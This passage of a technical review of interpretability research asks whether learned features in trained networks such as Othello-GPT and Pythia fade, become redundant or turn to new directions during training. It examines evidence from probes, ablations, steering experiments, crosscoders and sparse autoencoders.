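$$\Psi = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_i I(X_t^i; V_{t+1})$$

The researchers added a correction for information that pairs of units share. $\Psi$ fell until about epoch 10, then rose until training ended at epoch 100. Prediction error decreased throughout, and $V$ became more aligned with the true state. When they scrambled the training targets, $\Psi$ still dipped but didn't recover, so the early dip doesn't depend on learning how the systems behave.

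Parameter-space compression is a separate measure of whether networks with different fixed settings arrive at similar representations. It is 1 when the representation has no detectable trace of the settings. It rose from 0.78 to 0.96, with half of the increase complete by about epoch 8, about 32 epochs before $\Psi$ had made half of its recovery.

Rajpal and Goodman therefore found both compression and a state that became easier to read, the opposite of late fading. Their formula for estimating the alignment assumes normal distributions and detects only linear relationships, so a linear probe would probably show the same trend. But each input already contains the full state, so the network doesn't have to infer it. $V$ also covers only three of the ten directions, so part of the improvement may come from the state taking up a larger share of the variance.

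In the other study, the network does have to infer the state. Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, trained recurrent networks to track a changing number $z$ from noisy measurements $x$:

$$z_{t+1} = 0.75\,z_t + \text{noise}, \qquad x_t = z_t + \text{noise}$$

Each sequence has 40 steps, and the level of measurement noise varies between sequences. An ideal observer would maintain a posterior, the probability of every possible value of $z$ given the measurements so far. The network has only 13 hidden units, and its training rewards only a good estimate of $z$, not a correct posterior.

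Kalburge and Lengyel tested the hidden units with a method they call the functional information bottleneck. They trained one nonlinear probe, with 512 hidden neurons, to recover the posterior, and others to recover the measurements from 0, 1, 2, 4 and 7 steps earlier. If the network computes the posterior and discards everything else, the posterior probe should succeed and the measurement probes should mostly fail.

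Both tests are necessary because the measurements determine the posterior, so a strong enough probe could compute the posterior from stored measurements. To show what this would look like, the researchers built a "copycat" network that only stores the last 13 measurements, as well as a benchmark that encodes the correct posterior.

The posterior became harder to read during training and ended up considerably less readable than in either benchmark, even though the network estimated $z$ accurately. Meanwhile, the measurements became easier to recover. Compression can't easily explain why the posterior became less readable, since the network was retaining more of its input. The pattern was similar with only five hidden units, where storing measurements is a poor strategy.

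The training goal may explain the decline instead. The network's answer depends on the centre of the posterior, but the network is never scored on the width. In the work by Ehrlich and colleagues, the network's predictions depended almost entirely on the belief states, and these stayed readable. Perhaps networks keep as much of a belief as their training loss rewards. One could test this by training the same recurrent network to output the whole posterior and checking whether the decline disappears.

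A simpler task in the same study comes closest to linking compression with fading. The network estimates one stimulus from two groups of simulated neurons, whose signal strength varies. In one version, Kalburge and Lengyel trained it on weak signals and tested it on stronger ones. The posterior was highly readable at first, but the network gradually lost information about its inputs. By the end, it still estimated the stimulus but had lost the uncertainty, behaving like a system that gets the centre of the posterior right but always assumes the same width. This happened most clearly when the test signals differed from those in training, so it may not occur under familiar conditions.

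Both tasks used a large posterior probe of fixed size, and Kalburge and Lengyel leave the effect of probe size to future work. So when the posterior became harder to read, the hidden units may have either lost the information or stored it in a form too complicated for that probe.

### Telling the three changes apart

Two measurements at every layer and checkpoint could distinguish the three kinds of compression: the feature's share of the variance, and the accuracy of nonlinear probes with increasing numbers of hidden units. The table shows what to expect when a linear probe's score falls.

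| Change in the layer | Share of variance | Nonlinear probes of rising size |
|---|---|---|
| The feature takes up less of the variation | Falls but stays above zero | Little better than a linear probe with enough training examples |
| The feature becomes a parity | Falls to zero | Recover the feature |
| The layer loses the feature | Falls to zero | Stay at their baseline |

The share of activation variance that a feature explains can't show whether the feature is stored as a parity of two directions or has been lost. With a parity, the average activation vector is the same for "yes" and "no", so the feature's value doesn't help predict the activations. Only the nonlinear probes can distinguish the two cases.

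Larger probes need their own baselines because they can memorise examples. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, therefore trains probes of every size on both true and shuffled labels. If extra hidden units help only with the true labels, the probe has found information in the activations.

A shuffled-label control doesn't rule out the possibility that the probe, rather than the network, worked out the board. A large enough probe could do this by replaying the Othello game from traces of the moves in the activations. Researchers should therefore also train probes of the same size on the raw list of moves and on the activations of an untrained network. The trained layer's score is evidence that training made the board easier to decode there only if it beats both of these baselines.

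The linear comparison also needs care. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) defines a "probe gap" as the accuracy of a nonlinear probe minus a linear score at the same layer, but it takes the linear score from the model's own output step. Such a gap could also mean that the feature is linear but points in a direction the output step doesn't use. A refitted linear probe avoids this ambiguity.

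A transformer's activations almost always identify its whole input, so a sufficiently powerful probe with enough data might recover the board at any checkpoint. Measuring how large a probe must be to reach a given accuracy would be more informative. If a linear probe were enough midway through training but a later checkpoint required 64 hidden units, the feature would have changed form in that layer. If no probe of practical size beat the baselines any more, the layer would have discarded the feature, as far as a probe can test.

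## Did the feature become redundant?

No study has yet shown that a world-state feature faded because it became redundant. Trained networks often contain features that a probe can read but that hardly affect the output. In the clearest case that researchers followed through training, such a feature stayed readable for hundreds of thousands of steps. So redundancy alone doesn't seem to be enough to make a feature fade.

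A feature can be redundant in two senses. The network may hold the same information somewhere else, so losing one copy does not hurt performance, or the output may no longer depend on the information. In the toy grid, layer 3 could lose the board because layer 2 also holds it, or because layer 3 already contains the legal moves and nothing after it uses the board.

To look for another copy of the feature, a researcher removes the probe's directions from the activations and trains a new probe on what is left. If the new probe succeeds, there was another copy. To test whether the output depends on the feature, the researcher patches or steers it and checks whether the output changes.

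### Looking for a second copy

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) ran the removal test on a fully trained Othello-GPT. For each square, they trained a linear probe for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on the residual stream after layer 5 (the sixth of eight, as numbering starts at zero). The probes were right 99.4% of the time on new games.

Such a probe has three weight vectors, one per answer, but only the differences between them affect which answer wins. Two directions therefore describe the whole probe. Singh and colleagues set the activations to zero along both:

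$$h' = h - UU^{\top}h$$

The columns of $U$ are two perpendicular unit vectors that span the probe's directions. The researchers then retrained the probe on $h'$ with the same games. Its accuracy fell to 33%, which they describe as random. They conclude that the board representation is unique.

The retrained probe's 33% accuracy would match random guessing if the three answers were equally common, but in Othello always guessing "empty" is right more than half the time. The 33% may be an equally weighted average of the probe's accuracy on each of the three answers. If it is the share of all guesses that were correct, the probe did worse than always guessing "empty", which would suggest a fault in the retraining.

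Taken at face value, the result rules out a second linear copy of a square's state in that layer, outside the directions the first probe used. It doesn't rule out a nonlinear copy, or copies in other layers or at the positions of earlier moves. It also comes from one finished network, so it can't show whether there were more copies earlier in training.

Copies of board information elsewhere in the network matter in Othello-GPT. Li and colleagues expected that editing the board in a single layer would rarely work, because later layers can use attention to retrieve unedited board information from earlier positions. So they edited the latest position after layer 4 and again after every later layer. Between edits, the network partly restored the original board. With all five edits, predictions averaged 0.12 errors on boards that can occur in legal play, compared with 2.68 without edits.

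Other networks fail the uniqueness test even within one layer. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained small networks to track a changing state, such as whether a string has contained an odd number of ones so far, or how many brackets are open. When Jiang removed the probe's directions and refitted the probe, it regained its original accuracy in every case checked. In a transformer that tracked brackets, accuracy was 1.000 both before the removal and after the refit.

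Jiang explains this with an activation that stores a feature $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$. If the first probe reads only the first number, removing its direction leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe can read the second. If the first probe gives both numbers equal weight, its direction is $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, and removing it deletes both copies, leaving $(0, 0)$. So a retrained probe can fail even if the layer stored the feature more than once.

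This might explain why Othello-GPT and Jiang's networks gave opposite results, but nobody has run both procedures on the same network. Language models resemble Jiang's networks in this respect. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), removing up to ten directions that distinguish languages cut a frozen probe's accuracy to 24–36% in three of four models, but a retrained probe still identified the language almost perfectly.

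### Changing the feature and watching the output

The board can be readable near the output of an Othello network even if the network doesn't use it there. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* describes an edit that makes an eight-layer network's activations encode the board after a different last move. If the network uses the board at that layer, its predictions should fit the other move. The edit worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. It had no visible effect in the last two layers, although a linear probe still read 99.5% of squares correctly there. The board was also readable in a one-layer network, but editing it didn't change the predictions as expected.

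This matches what redundancy predicts for layer 3 of the toy grid, except that the board didn't fade. An unused board stays in the residual stream unless a later layer writes over it, and leaving it there may do no harm. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports a similar result for image models that count objects. In the final layers, probes could read the count from the objects' tokens with over 90% accuracy, but patching those tokens no longer changed the answer.

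A network may also hold a feature that it has never used. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, trained a network to predict the next state of a pendulum. A linear probe recovered the pendulum's energy with an $R^2$ of 1.00. Liao and Cao then replaced the value along the probe's direction with the value from another pendulum state. The change in the prediction had a correlation of −0.01 with the change in energy, so the network seemed to ignore the energy feature. The network receives the pendulum's position and velocity, which determine its energy, and can predict the next state directly from them.

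An edit with no effect is weak evidence that the output doesn't depend on a feature, because a second copy of the feature can compensate for the edited one. Liao and Cao note that their method edits only one direction, so it underestimates how much a network uses a feature stored along several. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows how large this problem can be in the language model GPT-2 small, where eight of the 144 attention heads act as backups for three others. When the researchers ranked heads by the effect of removing each one alone, the ranking barely separated the backups from the rest (an AUC of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance). When they removed the three main heads before ranking the others, the AUC was 0.94.

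Jiang deals with hidden copies by removing one probe direction after another until no linear probe beats chance, then testing whether the network can still do its task. In two pretrained models, features that had looked unimportant when Jiang removed a single direction turned out to be essential. Removing all their directions reduced the models' accuracy by 71% and 89%, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3%.

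When a board feature fades from layer 3, the researcher should first patch that layer alone late in training. If this has no effect, the researcher should patch layers 2 and 3 together. If patching both changes the network's moves, the network still depends on the board feature, and layer 3 held only a redundant copy.

### Names and tasks in Pythia

At successive checkpoints, Ravulapalli and Chadha measured how readable a feature was and how steering it affected the output. Each prompt pairs several names with one-word tasks, adds distracting text and asks for one person's task. These pairings, or bindings, are not a world state. With six pairs, a random guess among the listed tasks is right 16.7% of the time.

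At a fixed middle layer, the bindings became more readable during training in the Pythia models with 1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, where probe accuracy ended between 65% and 71%. In the two smallest models, it ended close to the baseline. At the final layer of the 1.4B model, accuracy ended at about 38%, 31.7 percentage points below that model's best layer. Redundancy could contribute to this gap if late layers no longer need the binding once the model has computed the answer.

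The researchers also tried to fix the models' wrong answers by steering. At a layer chosen for each checkpoint, they added a vector half as long as the activation, pointing from the task named in the model's answer towards the task the probe decoded. For comparison, they steered towards the correct task and in a random direction. The table shows how many wrong answers each steering direction fixed.

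| Model | Training step | Wrong answers | Towards the correct task | Towards the probe's task | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,000 | 221 | 29 | 18 | 5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 8,000 | 214 | 98 | 35 | 7 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 143,000 | 182 | 159 | 100 | 15 |

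In the 1.4B model, steering towards the probe's answer repaired 3 of 324 errors at step 1,000 and 174 of 271 at the end of training. This increase would not be expected if the binding had become irrelevant to the output, because steering it should then have lost its effect.

Part of this growth probably comes from better probes. When the probe is right, steering towards its predicted task is the same edit as steering towards the correct task. At step 8,000 in the 1.4B model, steering towards the correct task repaired 183 more errors than steering towards the probe's task, so the probe must have been wrong on at least 183 of the 298, or 61%. The model already responded to the correct edit by then, so most of the later improvement may have come from the probe picking the right task more often. Ravulapalli and Chadha did not save the results for individual prompts needed to separate better probes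 from a stronger response to steering. Steering also shows only that a direction can change the output, not that the unedited model relies on it.

A probe often found the right task when the model gave a wrong one. It is tempting to conclude that the information was lost between the probed layer and the output, but Ravulapalli and Chadha give a counterexample. Suppose the right answer $Z$ is 0 or 1 equally often, the final activation is $R = Z$, and the network scores the two answers as

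$$S = (0,\; Z - 2)$$

The second score is −2 or −1, always below the first, so the network always answers 0. It is wrong whenever $Z$ is 1, and a probe on $R$ gives the right answer in all of those cases. But the network's output scores still contain the information needed to answer correctly, because a second score of −1 always means that the right answer is 1.

By the data processing inequality, the scores can't contain more information than the final activation, but they may contain less. Ravulapalli and Chadha trained one decoder on the final activations of Pythia-1.4B and another on its scores for the 25 candidate tasks. On the model's errors at the last checkpoint, the decoder trained on activations was not detectably better. But the test was weak. The decoders had 20 training examples per task and were tested on a new prompt format, and they were right on only 14% and 18% of these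 errors, about what random choice among the listed tasks would give.

The study has other limits, most of which Ravulapalli and Chadha state. The chosen layer differs between checkpoints in the steering test, and the decoder test used only one model and one test format. They also report rising probe accuracy in the 1B and 13B versions of OLMo-2, but their release doesn't include the code that produced those probes, so readers can't check how they chose the layers.

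Their methods also worked less well on information that a model has to compute. In a task about which box holds which object, probes recovered the original contents with 54–87% accuracy, but recovered the contents after later changes with at most 29% accuracy. An Othello board is more like the changed contents, so the rise in readable bindings may not apply to it.

### Why training builds features that the next move does not need

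Many squares on an Othello board have no effect on which moves are legal next, yet Othello-GPT represents them too. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) explain why in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. They call a feature useless at a given point in a sequence if an ideal predictor could predict the next token without it. For Othello, they count an occupied square as useful if flipping its disc would change the set of legal moves, and useless otherwise.

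Consider a disc in one corner that is useless at move 20. Training can still teach the network to represent it there, because the training signal (the gradient of the loss) reaches the weights by three routes:

$$\nabla L = \nabla L_{direct} + \nabla L_{pre\text{-}cached} + \nabla L_{shared}$$

The direct part comes from predicting the next move from the vector at move 20, and it gives no reason to store the corner. The pre-cached part comes from later predictions. If attention at move 30 reads the vector at move 20, storing the corner there can improve the prediction at move 30. The shared part comes from the transformer using the same weights at every position, and it doesn't pass through the vector at move 20. Weights trained to compute the corner at move 30, where it matters, also compute it at move 20.

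To measure the three parts, Rofin and colleagues trained a six-layer Othello network and fitted probes to the finished version. They then repeated the training exactly, with the same starting weights and data. At each step, they calculated how far each part of the gradient would reduce the mismatch

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(w \cdot r_{\theta} - w \cdot r_{\theta^*}\right)^2$$

Here $w$ is the probe's direction, $r_\theta$ is the vector in the network being trained, and $r_{\theta^*}$ is the vector in the finished one. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the total influence of each part. A positive value means the part helped build the feature.

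| Part of the training signal | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

The direct signal had no detectable effect on useless squares, but the other two signals produced a representation of them. This representation was weaker than the one for useful squares at every layer, and the difference grew with depth. These results come from one training run and cover only 16 central squares at every fourth move.

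Rofin and colleagues also trained "myopic" networks, in which no training signal from later predictions could reach earlier positions. This removes the pre-cached part. In the myopic Othello network, probes detected a much weaker representation of the board. That network also trained less stably and ended up worse at its task, which may partly explain the weaker representation. On a simpler task that requires two consecutive attention steps, myopic training lowered accuracy from 99% to 76%.

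By contrast, when Liao and Cao trained a network to predict the next state of a wave, a probe could barely read the wave's energy ($R^2$ = 0.13). A network that predicts one state from another has no later positions to compute features for and no other positions to share weights with, so only the direct signal remains. This may be why the wave network didn't develop an energy feature, which it didn't need for its predictions. However, a probe could read energy in the pendulum network, so some unneeded features appear anyway.

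### Could training drop these features later?

Rofin and colleagues' account allows for a network to lose a feature later, but they studied how features emerge, not whether they are lost. Their method would also miss a temporary feature, because it measures progress towards the finished network. If the network had learned to represent a square and then lost that feature, the finished network would have no direction for that square. Using a checkpoint from midway through training as the target would avoid this problem.

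The model's representation of a square could lose support if later positions stopped reading it from earlier ones, because the pre-cached signal would then disappear. The shared signal would remain as long as the square mattered at other points in the game, which should protect the board representation in the layers that compute it. Fading seems more likely in the deepest layers, because the difference between useful and useless squares is greatest there.

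Evidence from language models suggests that a weaker training signal doesn't have to lead to fading. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, followed 12 linguistic features, such as parts of speech, through 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models. For each feature, they calculated the share $\pi$ of the squared loss gradient that fell within the probe's directions, and compared it with the share expected for random directions:

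$$OE = \log_2 \frac{\pi}{k/d}$$

Here $k$ is the number of probe directions and $d$ is the length of the activation vector. If 1% of the dimensions receive 4% of the squared gradient, $OE$ is 2. They then subtracted the $OE$ of probes trained on random labels.

In Pythia-1B, the result for the seven features with discrete labels mostly peaked between steps 64 and 1,000. For six of them, it then declined but stayed above zero. Probe scores usually rose throughout training. The loss thus became relatively less sensitive to these features while they became easier to read. The result is a share, so it can also decline because other directions have become more important.

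The clearest case of a little-used feature that lasted is in Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*. They trained two-layer transformers on balanced strings of 20 or more kinds of bracket. To close a bracket correctly, the network has to find the latest one that is still open. Probes could also read the depth, the number of brackets still open, and their readings had a correlation of 0.67 with the true value. Like an Othello board, depth is a state the network has to infer from the sequence.

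Removing the depth directions from the residual stream hardly affected the predictions, but blocking attention from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points. Yet depth became readable within 5,000 steps and remained readable until training ended at step 500,000.

The network may still have used depth, however. When Sharma and colleagues removed directions aligned with their probes from the attention calculation, attention to the right bracket collapsed. So the network may use such information to direct attention and then no longer use it in the residual stream. The researchers also didn't retrain the depth probe after removing its directions, so a second copy of the depth information could have survived, as in Jiang's networks.

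Depth may have lasted because they set weight decay to zero, so a weight that received no training signal would not shrink. In its common form, weight decay multiplies every weight by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at each step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of the decay. With their learning rate of 0.0003 and a typical $\lambda$ of 0.1, a weight that received no other training signal would shrink to about 5% of its size in 100,000 steps.

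*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), an analysis of networks that learn one task after another, identifies the same mechanism. A feature that is inactive in the new task receives no gradient, which protects it, but weight decay makes inactive or weakly contributing features fade. Nobody has demonstrated this for a world-state feature. In Othello-GPT, many of the weights that compute the state of a useless square also compute the states of useful ones, so training would keep renewing those weights.

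One could test this by training the same Othello network with and without weight decay and probing for useful and useless squares separately at every layer and checkpoint. If redundancy causes fading, the features for useless squares should fade first, mainly in the deepest layers. If they fade only with weight decay, the decay is shrinking them, rather than more useful features overwriting them.

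## Can the same feature survive in a different direction?

A feature can keep its content while its direction changes. A frozen probe then becomes less accurate, but a refitted probe can read the feature as well as before. Many features in language models seem to change direction during training, especially early on. Nobody has yet tracked a world-state feature in this way.

### A turn of 60 degrees

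Suppose a layer has two dimensions and stores who owns one square of an Othello board. Let $y$ be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Midway through training, the layer stores $y$ along the direction (1, 0), and a probe that reads this direction gets the full signal. By a later checkpoint, the direction has turned by 60°, to about (0.5, 0.87). The frozen probe still reads only the first coordinate:

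$$(1, 0) \cdot y\,(\cos 60^\circ, \sin 60^\circ) = y \cos 60^\circ = 0.5\,y$$

The probe's signal has halved. If other features add normally distributed variation with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction, the frozen probe's accuracy falls from 97.7% to 84.1%. A refitted probe reads along the new direction and still gets 97.7%. After a turn of 90°, the frozen probe would be at chance, and after 120° it would be right only 15.9% of the time. Accuracy well below chance is therefore a sign that the feature has turned, because a vanished feature would leave the probe at chance.

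A frozen probe can fail sooner if other features turn too. Suppose the layer also stores the owner of a second square, $z$, along (0, 1), and nothing else varies. If both directions turn by 60° together, the frozen probe outputs $0.5y - 0.87z$. The second term always outweighs the first, so the probe's prediction depends only on the second square, and its accuracy on the first is 50%. The layer still stores both features, and a refitted probe can recover $y$ without interference from $z$.

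If only the direction for $y$ turns, it ends up 30° from the direction for $z$, and the two overlap. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* measures how much space a feature has to itself as its allocated capacity. With feature directions $\phi$ of length 1, this gives

$$C_y = \frac{(\phi_y \cdot \phi_y)^2}{\sum_j (\phi_y \cdot \phi_j)^2} = \frac{1}{1 + \cos^2 30^\circ} \approx 0.57$$

compared with 1 before the turn. To avoid $z$ completely, a refitted probe has to give up half of the signal for $y$, which matters as soon as the layer contains other variation. The paper therefore separates two kinds of damage. If a feature turns but keeps its capacity, realigning whatever reads it repairs the damage. Later layers can't restore lost capacity.

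A network's later layers also have to read its features. In ordinary training, these layers learn alongside the feature and can adjust as its direction changes, so the change need not harm the predictions. But they don't always adjust quickly enough. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared refitted probes on Pythia's last layer with the model's own output step, the matrix that converts activations into a score for each token. Both were tested on whether a subject is singular or plural, as in "The keys to the cabinet", which needs "are". At step 512 of Pythia-6.9B's training, the probe was close to perfect, while the model's own choice of verb was at chance. Even the best output step taken from another intermediate checkpoint did no better. In small models trained for the paper, a faster-learning output step closed a similar gap sooner.

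A feature that changes direction counts as surviving only if its content stays the same. In OLMo-2-7B, for example, the fact address changed direction because its content switched from names to order of mention, so it does not count as having survived.

### How a crosscoder follows a feature

Refitted probes need labels, which most features of a language model lack. Researchers can instead train a separate SAE at each checkpoint, as Järve and colleagues did for images, but matching their features afterwards is error-prone. As He and colleagues point out, SAEs with different random starting weights learn partly different features.

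A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for all checkpoints. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, ran the same text through many checkpoints of a model and collected each token's activation vector at one layer. For a token $x$, let $a^t(x)$ be the vector at checkpoint $t$. The crosscoder first combines the vectors from all checkpoints into one list of feature activations, most of them zero:

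$$f(x) = \sigma\left(\sum_t W_{enc}^{t}\, a^{t}(x) + b\right)$$

It then reconstructs each checkpoint's vector from this shared list, using a separate decoder matrix for each checkpoint:

$$\hat a^{t}(x) = W_{dec}^{t}\, f(x) + b^{t}$$

Column $i$ of a checkpoint's decoder matrix is feature $i$'s direction at that checkpoint, and the column's length is the feature's decoder norm. Training reduces the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features. The penalty grows with the decoder norm, so a feature that doesn't help reconstruction at some checkpoint ends up with a norm near zero there.

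An invented feature in two dimensions shows how to interpret the result:

| Checkpoint | Decoder vector | Norm | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.01, 0.02) | 0.02 | Not yet present |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 1.00 | Emerged |
| 3 | (0.5, 0.87) | 1.00 | Turned by 60° without shrinking |
| 4 | (0.05, 0.09) | 0.10 | Almost vanished, without turning |

The angle between checkpoints 1 and 2 is meaningless, because a vector that short could point anywhere.

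Ge and colleagues tested whether a feature's norm indicates that the feature is present. They trained new linear probes at each checkpoint to predict when a feature was active, and compared each probe's error with the feature's norm. The average correlation was −0.867, so features with a larger norm were usually easier to read. However, the probes' training labels came from the crosscoder, so the test can't reveal features that the crosscoder missed or divided wrongly.

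A second measure looks at what the feature does. *Crosscoding Through Time* estimates how much the model's preference for the correct verb would change if a feature were set to zero. This indirect effect, $IE$, gives each checkpoint a share of the feature's total effect:

$$R_i^{t} = \frac{|IE_i^{t}|}{\sum_{s} |IE_i^{s}|}$$

A feature with effects of 0.6, 0.6 and 0 at three checkpoints has shares of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so it no longer matters for this task at the last checkpoint. When the researchers removed important features one at a time, these shares were better than decoder norms at predicting which checkpoint's performance would drop more. In Pythia-1B, the rank correlation was 0.945 for the shares and 0.787 for decoder norms.

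### Two studies of pretraining

Ge and colleagues studied the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B at 32 checkpoints, with dictionaries of up to 98,304 features. The features present in the random starting weights dropped and recovered around step 128, then gradually decayed. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, and more complex ones tended to peak later.

Once formed, most features in Pythia-160M lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. Twenty of the 32 checkpoints are from before step 10,000, so a feature that appeared at step 1,000 and stayed until the end would be present at 21 of the 32, or 66%. A lifetime above 60% therefore leaves little room for a feature to disappear late in training.

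Ge and colleagues also report that most features turned sharply around step 1,000, ending up nearly perpendicular to their earlier directions. The features then turned more slowly, and their final directions still resembled those just after step 1,000. Ge and colleagues don't say how many features turned, and the sharp turn may be partly an artefact. The statistic covers features that emerged during training, most of which hardly existed before step 1,000. Their early decoder vectors may be as meaningless as the first row of the toy table, and two random directions in a space of hundreds of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. The slower turning afterwards is better evidence that established features changed direction.

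*Crosscoding Through Time* compares fewer checkpoints but more models. Its crosscoders have 16,384 features and cover each model's middle layer. For each of three checkpoints, the researchers selected the ten features with the largest effect on verb agreement. The table counts all the features selected for each model, using the paper's lists of their shares.

| Model | Checkpoints (billions of tokens) | Features selected | Mainly before the final checkpoint | Shared with the final checkpoint | Mainly at the final checkpoint |
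|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 1, 4, 286 | 24 | 11 | 4 | 9 |
| OLMo-1B | 4, 33, 3,048 | 23 | 10 | 6 | 7 |
| BLOOM-1B | 6, 55, 341 | 20 | 10 | 4 | 6 |

Between 43% and 50% of these features mattered mainly before the end of training. Far fewer lost nearly all their effect: four features in Pythia, six in OLMo and two in BLOOM had a final share of 5% or less. The selection also favours features that change, because it includes any feature that was important at even one checkpoint.

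In Pythia and OLMo, the set of features important for verb agreement kept changing after the middle checkpoint, though accuracy had largely levelled off by then. But a feature with no effect on verb agreement may still be readable, or may matter for something else. The shares also don't measure direction, so they can't show how many features changed direction.

One feature in Pythia-1B, which responds to the word "man", had 52% of its effect at 1 billion training tokens, 1% at 4 billion and 46% at 286 billion. The network may have stopped using the feature for a while, or another dictionary entry could just as well have covered the word in between.

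### Life histories from separate dictionaries

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained separate SAEs and matched their features afterwards. They studied four layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000. They recorded how strongly each feature responded to each of 20,000 tokens, then paired features at consecutive checkpoints one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest total correlation and keeping only pairs with a correlation of at least 0.5. They counted unmatched new features as births and unmatched old ones as deaths. Because this method compares what features respond to, a feature can still be matched if its direction changes.

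The birth rate per step fell about 40-fold after the first 1% of training, and roughly another 10-fold over the rest. The study has no checkpoint between step 0 and step 1,000, so it can't show when in that interval the features formed.

Stecher and colleagues found a small group of unusually long-lasting features, which they call persistent carriers and could follow through at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. There were 51 in Pythia-160M and 49 in Pythia-410M, of which 73% and 59% were present by step 1,000. They then linked a broad feature to a narrower one in a later layer if the broad one was active on a large enough share of the narrow one's tokens, and more often than expected by chance. By the end of training, chains of these links connected the carriers to 64% of all active features in Pythia-160M and 53% in Pythia-410M, up from 31% and 23% at step 1,000.

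Stecher and colleagues describe these features as organised by the carriers, but the links record only overlapping activity, so they don't show that the carriers caused the other features to form. The carriers with the largest effect also aren't necessarily meaningful concepts. Removing all 51 carriers from Pythia-160M raised the prediction loss by 0.90 nats. Removing only the 32 with fairly clear meanings raised it by 0.001 nats, while removing the other 19, mostly features for encoding errors and fragments of characters, raised it by 0.91.

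The carriers provide the clearest evidence that a feature can survive in a new direction. At step 1,000, their responses to the test tokens already correlated strongly with their final responses, but their decoder directions were barely more similar to the final ones than random directions would be. Those directions moved toward the final ones over the rest of training. The researchers chose these features because their responses could be matched across checkpoints, which partly explains the early stability of the responses, but this selection did not require the directions to change.

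To test whether the change in direction mattered, Stecher and colleagues put each carrier's old direction from step 1,000 back into the finished model's SAEs. In Pythia-160M, this raised the loss by 0.96 nats, slightly more than removing the carriers altogether. In Pythia-410M, restoring the old directions raised the loss by 0.61 nats, while removing the carriers raised it by 0.52. The finished network could no longer use the old directions, just as a frozen probe can't detect a feature whose direction has changed.

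The directions in Stecher and colleagues' study seem less stable after step 1,000 than those in Ge and colleagues' study. This may be because step 1,000 falls in the middle of the turn that Ge and colleagues describe, and Stecher and colleagues' next checkpoint is at step 10,000. Xu, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, also found that directions kept drifting after features had acquired a clear meaning, before eventually settling. Xu and colleagues started each checkpoint's SAE from the previous one so that features kept their numbers, but some features came to respond to a different word or concept under the same number.

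### How a surviving feature can seem to vanish

The studies disagree more about how long features last. Most of Ge and colleagues' features persisted once formed. Stecher and colleagues grouped features into quarters by how broadly they responded at step 1,000. They could follow only 0.6% of the narrowest quarter to the end of training in Pythia-160M and 0.4% in Pythia-410M, compared with 43% and 38% of the broadest quarter. Matching errors could explain part of this, because a feature has to be matched five times between step 1,000 and the end. If each match succeeded 70% of the time, only 17% of unchanged features would seem to survive.

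A feature can seem to die because it splits. Suppose a feature that is either on or off splits into four, each covering a quarter of its tokens. The correlation between the old feature and each new one is then just under 0.5, so Stecher and colleagues' method would record one death and four births. Crosscoders can also split features, even over time. Ge and colleagues found three dictionary entries for long repeated passages of text, each present during a different period of training. When they searched for similar directions, they found three such entries in their smallest dictionary and eight in their largest, although each checkpoint after step 2,000 used almost exactly one. Anyone who followed a single entry would see the feature vanish suddenly, even though the concept was present throughout.

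Merging has a similar effect. *Crosscoding Through Time* reports that BLOOM-1B first had separate features for relative pronouns in different languages and later had shared ones. The language-specific features disappear from the dictionary, but the network can still detect the pronouns. One-to-one matching can pair at most one of the old features with the merged one, so the rest are counted as deaths.

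Thresholds can hide a feature that has only weakened or narrowed. Stecher and colleagues count a feature as active only if it responds to at least 0.5% of the test tokens, or 100 of 20,000. A feature that went from 110 tokens to 90 would no longer count. Their SAEs also keep only the 32 strongest features for each token, so the 32nd-strongest feature can disappear because another has grown stronger.

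A feature may also have moved to a layer that nobody examined. Stecher and colleagues covered four of 12 layers in the smaller model and four of 24 in the larger one. *Crosscoding Through Time* covers one layer per model. Ge and colleagues covered every layer of Pythia-160M but trained a separate crosscoder for each, so the dictionaries don't link a feature in one layer to the same feature in another.

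The choice of checkpoints also affects how many features appear to decay. He and colleagues fitted a crosscoder to the weights of Pythia-1B's output step instead of its activations. They found that 24% of the features decayed early when they included checkpoints from the very start of training, but only 0.02% did when they used only checkpoints from step 256 onwards. Most of the early decay was therefore probably the loss of structure from the random starting weights, not of anything the model had learned.

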